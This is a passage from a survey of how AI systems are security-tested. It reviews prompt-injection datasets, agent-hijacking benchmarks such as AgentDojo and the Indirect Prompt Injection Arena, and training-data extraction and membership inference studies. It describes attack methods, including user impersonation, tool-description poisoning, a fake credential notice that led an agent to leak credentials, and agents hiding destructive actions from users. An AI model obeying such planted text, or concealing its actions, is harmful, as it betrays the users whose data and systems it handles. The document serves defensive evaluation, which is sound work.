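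Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase achieved the whole goal. Teams that beat a defence needed an average of 89 attempts against a text classifier and 506 against a language model used as a filter. The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody got past all of them together on GPT-4o-mini. However, the combined defences also flagged 10% of a sample of real business emails, which would be too many for most companies.

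### How these datasets go wrong

A filter may score well on a dataset because its developer trained it on the same texts. This is hard for outsiders to check. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) looked for BIPIA and other benchmark attacks in the training data of injection filters, but only two developers had published enough for a search. The search could find only exact copies, so it would miss reworded attacks.

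*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports an audit in which a filter's developers checked test prompts for overlap with its training data. They found overlap for 27.1% of the prompts in a Russian injection test and 21.3% of those in Aegis-2.0, a general safety dataset. An English version of the same injection test showed an overlap of only 0.07%, because the search couldn't recognise translated text. A low overlap may therefore just mean that the copies are in another language.

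Overlap doesn't always raise a score. When the developers removed 199 exact matches from Aegis-2.0, the filter's F1 score went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. This result covers only one filter and one dataset, and the developers left the reworded copies in place.

Near-duplicates make a collection look more varied than it is. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed a later, larger release of Tensor Trust. The release's 563,349 records, which include players' tests of their own defences, contained 271,378 distinct texts. Grouping texts with similar spelling reduced these to 121,226 families. Even this figure is probably too high, because a research assistant who examined 30 pairs that narrowly missed being grouped together judged that 73% used the same technique.

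Comparing texts only by their wording can miss close paraphrases. *Confidently Wrong* compared texts by shared wording and found no near-duplicates across its sources. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) also compared meanings. It found that AdvBench shared few long word sequences with the training texts, but about 15% of AdvBench closely paraphrased them, three times its limit for using a dataset. A collection used to both train and test a filter should also not be split at random, because copies of the same text will end up in both parts. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting by team and by phase.

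Labels can also be wrong, especially in jailbreak sets. AdvBench's original rule counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Chao and colleagues compared this rule with expert labels on 300 replies. It matched the expert labels 56% of the time and flagged 64.2% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) reexamined recorded successes in four datasets, including JailbreakBench. It rejected a substantial share because the replies were false, off topic or badly structured, but accepted all 77 successes in one dataset, JailbreakQR.

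Tensor Trust's success labels follow the game's rules but can mislead a tester. The game counted an attack as successful only if the model's whole reply was "access granted". Chen and colleagues found 9,621 received attacks recorded as failures even though the reply began with these words, because it then continued, for example with an offer of help. A reader who checked 104 such replies thought that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. Testers who want to know whether the model obeyed the attacker should relabel these cases.

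Old attacks also become less effective when they depend on quirks of one model. The rare word that spread through Tensor Trust exploited a fault in GPT-3.5, which was the defending model in 78% of the attacks on other players in the larger release. Attacks that read like ordinary requests from colleagues have stayed effective for longer. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject on models not used in the contest, 58% succeeded on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. The GPT-5 rate is far above its 0.2% on template-based tests, but the replay counted any unauthorised use of the sending tool as a success, which is easier to achieve than the whole attack required in the contest.

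Most prompts are in English, a limitation that the Chinese dataset JailBench exposed. Srivastava and colleagues describe tests in English, Spanish and Hindi, which would show whether a protection works equally well in each language. The English prompts can also be unrealistic. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse blunt phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" and "commit identity theft", which real criminals would rarely type. A model can learn to refuse requests containing such phrases and still help someone who hides the purpose of a request.

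### The dispute over publishing working attacks

Researchers disagree about whether to publish attacks that work. Chao and colleagues argue for publishing because others can't reproduce a result without the attack text and developers can use it to train safer models. They also point out that some websites that collected jailbreaks have gone offline. Abdelnabi and colleagues released all of LLMail-Inject under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. They consider the risk limited because the attacks have a narrow goal in a simulated email program.

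One objection to publishing attack prompts is that attackers can copy them. Data from the game Tensor Trust provide unusually direct evidence that people do this. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but never reached the player. Among successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, 23.2% used a text that the player had received before first using it.

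Of the breached players who returned within a week, 78% also changed their defence, and similar attacks then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them, relative to other players. Most of the reuse came from people who were already attacking others. Since the game rewarded attacks, these figures can't predict how often a company's staff would misuse a security report, but they show that one published text can be used for both attack and defence.

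Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe the technique without giving the full text. Leaving out the text would stop simple copying, but a description can still help an attacker who has a good language model. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of 12 kinds of technique, drawn from successful attacks, and had it write 500 new ones. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. There was no comparison with attacks written by GPT-5.4 without the list, so it is unclear how much the list helped.

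Several datasets compromise between openness and safety. HackAPrompt used a harmless phrase as its main goal, so nobody had to produce dangerous content. The Gandalf dataset's licence forbids attacks on a system without its owner's consent, which gives honest users clear rules but won't stop a criminal. The b3 team withheld its strongest attacks and offered model providers a chance to fix their systems before the release. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks from their competition, all of which had worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed model. They gave AI companies the attacks on their own models, gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States, and offer to run the complete benchmark for others.

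Withholding attacks also prevents developers from training on the test, but it leaves outsiders with a much weaker one. In b3, the public attacks have an average score of 0.18 out of 1, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the private benchmark. A company that runs only the public set could easily overestimate its model's safety. Publishing old attacks in full and keeping recent ones private for a limited time would probably serve most testers best, if the private set is replaced regularly. Dziemian and colleagues plan new competitions every quarter for this reason.

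### Which dataset answers which question

The older datasets in this table are best for comparisons with earlier research. None of them replaces attacks written for the tester's own application.

| Dataset | What it contains | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions | Does a new jailbreak method work on the goals that earlier papers used? |
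| HarmBench | 510 harmful goals, some with documents or images | Does a jailbreak or defence work across many kinds of harm? |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful goals, 100 harmless partners and an archive of attacks | Does a defence stop harmful requests without blocking harmless ones on the same topic? |
| BIPIA | About 35,000 cases from 50 templates | Which kinds of simple planted instruction does a filter miss? |
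| Open-Prompt-Injection | Pairs of ordinary tasks and a few attack templates | Does a defence keep the model on its original task under controlled conditions? |
| CyberSecEval | 251 text injections in the 2024 edition, later also images | Does a model keep to a rule or protect a secret in its system prompt? |
| HackAPrompt | Over 600,000 prompts against ten challenges | What techniques do people invent to override an application's instructions? |
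| Tensor Trust | Attacks together with the defences they faced | How do attacks spread, and how do defenders respond? |
| Gandalf | 279,675 attempts to obtain a password | How do different defences compare when players are assigned to them at random? |
| b3 | 210 strong private attacks and a weaker public set | Which model is the safest starting point for an agent? |
| LLMail-Inject | 208,095 distinct attack emails | Can a stranger's email get past a filter and make an assistant send a message? |

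## Simulated environments for testing agents

A simulated environment is a program that imitates a workplace, with dummy mailboxes, bank accounts or code repositories and the tools an agent needs to use them. Testers need one because a hijacked agent does harm through its actions, such as paying a thief, while a list of attack prompts only tests what a model writes. The attack succeeds only if the agent comes across the attacker's planted text during its work and then completes every step, such as opening a private file and emailing it to the attacker.

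### AgentDojo step by step

The best-known environment is *AgentDojo*, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive, a company's Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to a certain account. AgentDojo combines every user task with every goal in the same setting, so its 97 user tasks and 27 goals give

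40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases.

In one of these cases, the user asks how many appointments she has on a certain day, and the attacker wants a security code from her inbox. The harness first loads the simulated office, where some texts contain placeholders in places an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task includes a list of the tool calls that solve it, so AgentDojo can plant the attack in a text that the agent will read. Otherwise many attacks would fail only because the agent never opened the message containing them.

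The attack text comes from a separate function, which testers can replace. In the standard attack, the attacker addresses the model by name, claims to be the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. This succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o when both the user's and the model's names were correct, but in only about 23% when one was wrong. Leaving out both names gave a success rate of 45.8%, so an attacker who knows neither name does better not to guess.

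The agent then works on the request with the office's 24 tools. When it stops, two short programs compare the office before and after the run. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task. The other checks whether the attacker reached his goal, which here was to have the code sent to his address. Neither program uses a language model, because planted text that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

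The harness measures benign utility by running the 97 user tasks without any planted text, and utility under attack by running the 629 security cases. Most of the models tested in 2024 scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack, so an attack can do damage even if it only distracts the agent from its work.

AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains. If the agent can't reach the goal even when the user asks for it, a failed injection doesn't show that the agent is secure. This mattered in 2024, when weaker models often looked safer because they accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it. One goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal data to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, though it often did one. In the Slack setting,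 where attackers control much of what the agent reads, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time.

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, so scores need to be reported with the benchmark version. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs the agent. The documentation for the Inspect Evals version of *AgentDojo* compares its results with those on the original leaderboard. With the same GPT-4o model and the same standard attack, the attack success rate was 31.4% in Inspect and 47.7% on the leaderboard. The two use different harnesses and may use different versions of the tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were closer, at 8.5% and 7.3%.

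### The US government's extension

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST, describes an extension of AgentDojo. CAISI staff fixed bugs in the existing cases and added three kinds of attacker's goal that they considered more serious, and attacks of all three kinds often succeeded. The first goal was to make the agent download and run a program from an unknown web address, and to test this, staff gave the agent a command line on an isolated virtual computer. The second was to steal data in bulk, for example by sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. The third was to send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was about to meet.

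CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's own attacks. They wrote new attacks using some of the office tasks and measured them on the others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings without being adapted to them. They are not public, so outsiders who run the extended benchmark get the new goals but only the old standard attack.

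CAISI then looked more closely at five goals. The agent carried them out 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between goals. It often succeeded in running a malicious script, which can give an attacker control of the user's computer. It succeeded less often in stealing files and demanding a ransom for them, but a company would still have reason to take that risk seriously.

When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, almost all of the attacks would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The remaining 20% suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently and others only by luck.

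### InjecAgent, WASP, OS-Harm and ART

Other benchmarks cover different kinds of agent or use a simpler setup. InjecAgent (Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a model one prepared tool result containing an attack and tests what the model does next, without letting it explore. WASP (Evtimov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that browse websites, and OS-Harm (Kuntz and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark reuses attacks from an earlier public competition by the security company Gray Swan.

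| Benchmark | Setting | When an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Simulated office, Slack chat, travel agency and bank | A program finds the attacker's goal fulfilled in the final state |
| InjecAgent | One prepared tool result, with no working environment behind it | The model calls the attacker's tool, or for data theft, reads the data and sends it |
| WASP | Working copies of websites | Two measures: the agent starts to follow the attacker, or it completes the goal |
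| OS-Harm | A virtual desktop with ordinary programs | A language model reads the record of the run and finds a safety violation |
| ART | Tool-using agents in many business scenarios | The agent breaks a rule set for the scenario |

These benchmarks define a successful attack so differently that their success rates can't be compared. WASP alone uses two measures, which give very different results. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) quotes WASP rates of 16% to 86%, but these are the rates at which agents started to follow the planted instruction. Agents finished the attacker's task far less often, in many cases because they weren't good enough at using a browser. This protection disappears as agents become more capable, so the higher figures are a better guide to future risk.

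InjecAgent takes few resources to run and is fine for a first check, but it doesn't test whether the agent would have opened the malicious message or whether it would still have completed the user's task.

### Environments for coding agents

Coding agents read other people's code, comments and error messages, and many of them can run commands. Several environments for testing them appeared in 2026. *GitInject* (2026) uses live workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub, where an agent may start work automatically when a stranger proposes a change. It reproduced eleven attacks with agents from four AI providers, according to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026).

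*INFUSE* (2026) plants attacks in several places, including the output of commands that the agent runs. In one case, the user asked an agent running GPT-4o-mini to remove weak encryption from a Python project. The output of the agent's first command included a fake notice that the agent had to verify cloud credentials before continuing. The agent opened the file with the user's credentials, copied them into a file in the project, and went back to fixing the encryption. Anyone who later received a copy of the project could have read the credentials.

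The wording of the user's request can also affect the result. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) collected 635 real prompts from screenshots posted on social media and sorted them into 15 styles, one of them extremely short and vague. It then used such styles in requests involving malicious versions of real GitHub projects, such as a request to install and build the project. A test that always uses the same careful instructions would miss any effect of style.

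RedClaw-Bench, part of *AutoRedClaw* (2026), also tests attacks that outlast a session. An instruction planted in a file such as AGENTS.md, which many coding agents read whenever they start work, can cause harm days later. In the benchmark's 30 simpler cases, where the attack happens within one session, OpenAI's Codex failed seven times (23.3%) and Anthropic's Claude Code five times (16.7%). *AutoRedClaw* concludes that Claude Code is more secure, but a difference of two failures could easily be due to chance.

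### Attacks through connected tools

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Each tool comes with a description that the model reads when deciding which tool to use. In an attack known as tool poisoning, whoever supplies the tool plants instructions in that description, and the agent may obey them even if it never calls the tool. The MCPTox benchmark tests this attack with real MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. MCPSecBench covers 17 types of attack on different parts of the system.

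In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that resists attacks in tool results also resists them in tool descriptions. They added an attacker-controlled tool to AgentDojo's four settings and ran each case twice, once with the attack text at the end of the tool's result and once with it at the end of the tool's description. Both runs used byte-identical attack text and the same user task, attacker's goal and success check. They tested 13 models in a total of 6,830 runs.

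GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks placed in tool results. When the same text was in the tool's description, it failed in 18% of the banking cases and 40% of the travel cases, with the other two settings in between. Gemini 3 Flash's average failure rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. A company choosing between these two models on the basis of AgentDojo's usual test would pick Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-4.1 would be safer if the main threat was a malicious tool supplier. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 reversed their ranking when the attack moved from the tool results to the description.

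Most models had no such large hidden weakness. Sakib and colleagues calculated that testing tool results alone would understate the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. A model's riskier location was usually the same in different settings. Results from three settings correctly predicted the riskier location in the fourth in 77% of cases, so a tester on a limited budget can use earlier results to decide where to attack first.

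On three models in the banking setting, repeating the user's request as a defence cut the success rate of attacks in tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%. It did not reduce the success rate of attacks in descriptions, which was 51.1% without the defence and 54.6% with it. A tool filter, which removes tools the task doesn't seem to need, stopped every attack in both places, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 65% to 27%.

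The experiment used AgentDojo's simulated tools instead of live MCP servers, and one main type of attack text. Text written specifically for tool results might well have got past GPT-5.4. The zero success rate therefore shows only how this model handles one familiar attack in one place, and testers should try several attacks in both places.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, covered all three main kinds of agent. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a screen. Of about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded.

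The harmful action always resembled the agent's real work. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug might receive an instruction to add a back door to the same program. This makes the attack harder to spot than one in which a calendar assistant transfers money. The coding scenarios used real open-source projects and conversations based on records of real coding sessions. In some of the tool scenarios, a language model simulated the tools' replies.

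Unlike AgentDojo, the arena required attackers to hide what they had done. The organisers argued that users mostly read an agent's final answer and rarely check the long list of its actions. In 32 scenarios, an attack therefore had to satisfy both the program that checked the agent's actions and the model that judged its answer. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model. Some scenarios also required the agent to deceive the user, for instance by presenting a destructive command as routine maintenance. The judge model received the conversation without the attacker's text, so the text couldn't influence its verdict.

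This requirement makes the published rates much lower than the share of attempts in which something harmful happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.5, carried out the action in 1% to 3% of attempts, whether or not they hid it. The rate for the action alone is more useful when the harm can't be undone, such as when an agent sends a private file to a thief, because admitting it afterwards doesn't get the file back.

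The rates are also lower because the organisers divided successes by all attempts, including rough drafts. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and asked for a verdict only when they thought it had worked. Overall, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the roughly 67,600 that participants submitted for judging.

Even Claude Opus 4.5, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they looked more like the data used in safety training. If so, less realistic scenarios may exaggerate the danger.

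The organisers call their attack success rates an upper bound, mainly because participants knew more than an outside attacker would. They had also asked companies to switch off any filters around their models. But the bound applies only to single-turn attacks, and a real attacker might send a second email after seeing what the first one did. The averages also mostly reflect a small group, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

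### How attacks carried over between models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that succeed on one model also work on others. They selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others. They left out the screen-based attacks for models that can't process images.

Attacks that had beaten strong models often worked on other models too. Only 44 of the selected attacks had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but between 44% and 81% of them succeeded on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A company may therefore learn very little from testing its agent with attacks collected from a weak model, while a small number from a strong model can be valuable.

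Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to get past strong safety training, and that most models share this weakness. That is plausible, but part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The attacks on Opus 4.5 came only from scenarios in which it had failed, and those scenarios were probably easier to attack on every model. Comparing results within single scenarios would separate the two explanations.

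Some attacks worked in many scenarios with only a few words changed. The largest group of these had 63 nearly identical texts telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all of them, so a single good idea can noticeably raise attack success rates on several models.

Many attacks that had succeeded once failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model, so a single success is not reliable evidence that an attack will work again.

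### How newer models score

Fixed attacks in the older environments no longer distinguish the best models. Two models that score close to zero on AgentDojo's standard attack may still differ greatly in security, as GPT-5.4's results with tool descriptions show. The public AgentDojo results in a Stanford collection cover 29 systems, none newer than 2025. The simulated office is still useful if testers use adaptive attacks or plant the attack text in new places.

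ART also became less useful as models improved. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview from spring 2026, reports that single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time and that the rate was still close to zero after 100 attempts. TechFeed reports that Anthropic later replaced ART because Claude models had almost reached its limit. Anthropic developed the replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. On this benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the same test.

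These rates are already so low that the new benchmark may soon be saturated too. Its attacks are also fixed, and newer Claude models may have learned from similar ones, because Anthropic received the arena's attacks on its own models for research.

In the summer of 2026, browser agents still differed widely in how well they resisted expert attacks. VentureBeat describes how professional red-teamers attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic reports that, without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 3.7% on Opus 5. The rate was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 but only 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, so buyers can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that with Anthropic's safeguards on, no attacks on Opus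 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Almost 3% of indirect attacks therefore succeeded, which is a lot for an agent that reads hundreds of messages a day if many of them are hostile. The figure can't be compared with Anthropic's because the scenarios and attacks were different.

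Researchers are also making the tasks harder. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks because most of their tasks don't depend on what the agent finds while working, so attackers can reuse the same template across tasks. AgentLure, a benchmark in *ARGUS* (2026), leaves details out of the user's request so the agent must look them up, and tailors its attacks to the surrounding documents. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn adds longer tasks in online shopping, GitHub and daily life, some of which include helpful instructions from third parties.

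The security company PromptArmor tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes its benchmark as the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarming results. However, a program rather than a model checks whether each attack worked, which makes doubtful attacks less likely to be counted as successes.

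## Tests for data leakage

An AI application can leak data in four ways, and each needs its own test. Passing one test gives little assurance about the other leaks. For example, a model that has memorised no private data can still forward a payroll file.

| What leaks | Basic test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Give the model the start of a training text, or plant a random secret before training | Known training texts, or control of the training |
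| System prompt | Try to recover the prompt, then check the result | The original prompt, or another way to confirm the text |
| Retrieved documents and other users' data | Put marked records in one account and look for them from another | Two test accounts |
| Data an agent sends out | Plant a marked file and watch every way out | A copy of the agent and its network logs |

### Extracting training data

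A model has memorised a text if its parameters encode that text. Extraction means getting the model to write the text out. The standard test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, which is long enough that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Testers usually have the model pick the most probable token at each step, which can miss memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. The model got the first 36 tokens right, but the correct next token was only the second most probable, and the rest of the output was wrong. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

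They therefore calculate the probability of the passage directly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

A single run of the model over the passage gives all 50 values, so no repeated sampling is necessary. The product is usually tiny. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, p would be only about 0.5%. The number of tries n needed to extract the passage with probability q then follows from the formula for repeated attempts:

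n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p).

For the Pythia passage, 17 tries give a 95% chance of success. An attacker looking for a phone or card number could realistically make that many tries, and can often check elsewhere whether a result is genuine.

Text that appears many times in the training data is easier to extract. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the open model Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens of a passage in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its training data, and in 48.5% when it occurred at least ten times. The 48.5% figure comes from only 26 passages. For OLMo 3, another open model, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 2.8%.

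Chat models are harder to test this way because they tend to answer a text instead of continuing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got around this by asking ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. With $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of public text. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorised ones in 16.9%.

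This divergence attack worked only on that model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing it. One of garak's leakage probes still uses the attack, but passing that probe means little today. A second experiment in the same study matters more to testers because it shows that the standard test can miss text a chat model has memorised. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had reproduced and gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a less chat-like version of GPT-3.5 completed 75%.

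Later training can also make memorised text easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports this effect for personal data in models trained to answer unrelated factual questions. A developer who tests only the original model could miss this leakage.

### How much of a book a model has memorised

Much of the recent evidence concerns books, partly because of copyright lawsuits. Books also make good test material because the tester has the correct text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The study moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%. Most models had not memorised most of the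 books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter novel from the opening words.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation and then kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after a jailbreak that took 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts to jailbreak and reproduced only 4.0%, because it refused to continue after the first chapter.

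These results come from the best runs, which used different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the four models. The researchers chose mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. Newer models have replaced all four. The study shows that commercial safeguards could fail badly, but it doesn't measure the risk in current products.

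A match with a training text proves memorisation only if the model couldn't have produced it otherwise. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence, for example, will do so whether or not it was trained on it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore run the same test on similar texts that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. With 5,000 of these controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, a passage counts as memorised only if its probability is higher than that of the 50th-highest control.

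The controls make a large difference for short matches. The open model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages from its training data. The controls gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. For 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Memorised text may also be impossible to extract in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author and concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the earlier book. But the least probable of these passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries to produce, and only 12.3% of the book could be extracted within 100,000 tries. The 12.3% figure is closer to the risk that a security tester wants to measure, although the 68.5% figure may matter to a court because a model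 that contains a copy could itself infringe copyright.

These distinctions are central to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. It tested 81 copyrighted books and reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a single book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, collected from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The detailed summaries in the prompts may also have revealed some of the wording, and the study ran no controls with books the models couldn't have seen.

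Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal of memorised text. The disagreement is about how much memorised text the study found. Cooper helped develop the competing methods and so is not a neutral critic, but the missing controls are a serious gap. Running the procedure on recent books would help settle the disagreement.

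### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data, even if nobody can extract it. Confirming that a text was included can itself be a leak. If a hospital trains a model on letters to cancer patients, knowing that a person's letter was included reveals the diagnosis.

The simplest attack flags texts to which the model gives a high probability. A refinement called Zlib also accounts for how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, because repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

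Early studies reported values around 0.8 for large language models, but many of these studies had a basic flaw. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a popular benchmark whose training texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose unseen texts were articles from 2023 or later. Other researchers built a classifier that only counted words, without using the model under attack. It identified 94.7% of the training articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, far better than the best published attack on that benchmark. The attacks may therefore have detected differences in date and topic instead of membership in the training data.

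Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a copy of a model saved partway through training. The members are texts the model has already been trained on, and the non-members are texts due later in training. Because the developer shuffled the texts before training, the two groups should differ only by chance, and the word-counting classifier could no longer tell them apart. Six published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters also did no better than guessing, within the margin of error.

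In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had somewhat more success with larger models. They matched the two groups by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, then tried 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, from Zlib, a simple attack. Zlib averaged 0.59 on text from the first stage of training and 0.78 on text from the middle stage, where curated maths problems were much easier to recognise than other data. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed the AUC of some attacks by as much as 0.42, which strongly supports the objection to the earlier studies.

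A stronger kind of attack trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The attack clearly beat random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model saw half of the data twice instead of all of it once. Success at membership inference did not correlate with success at extraction, so a tester can't use one to predict the other.

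An average can also hide a serious leak. If an attack identifies 1% of patients with near certainty and guesses about the rest, its AUC will be close to 0.5, even though those patients have lost their privacy. Researchers therefore also report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members.

Wang and colleagues have released their attacks and word-based checks as a free Python library, pandora_llm. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could leave out a random tenth of them and adapt the library to test whether an attack can distinguish the documents used for training from those left out. The random split matters more than the choice of attack. The library needs access to the model's probabilities or parameters, so it can't test a chatbot through its web page.

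### Planted canaries

A developer can also plant random secrets, called canaries, in the training data and measure how strongly the model has memorised them. Because the secrets are random, the model can't predict them from general knowledge. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced this method with sentences such as "The random number is", followed by nine random digits. After training, the tester ranks all the possible numbers by the probability the model gives them and calculates

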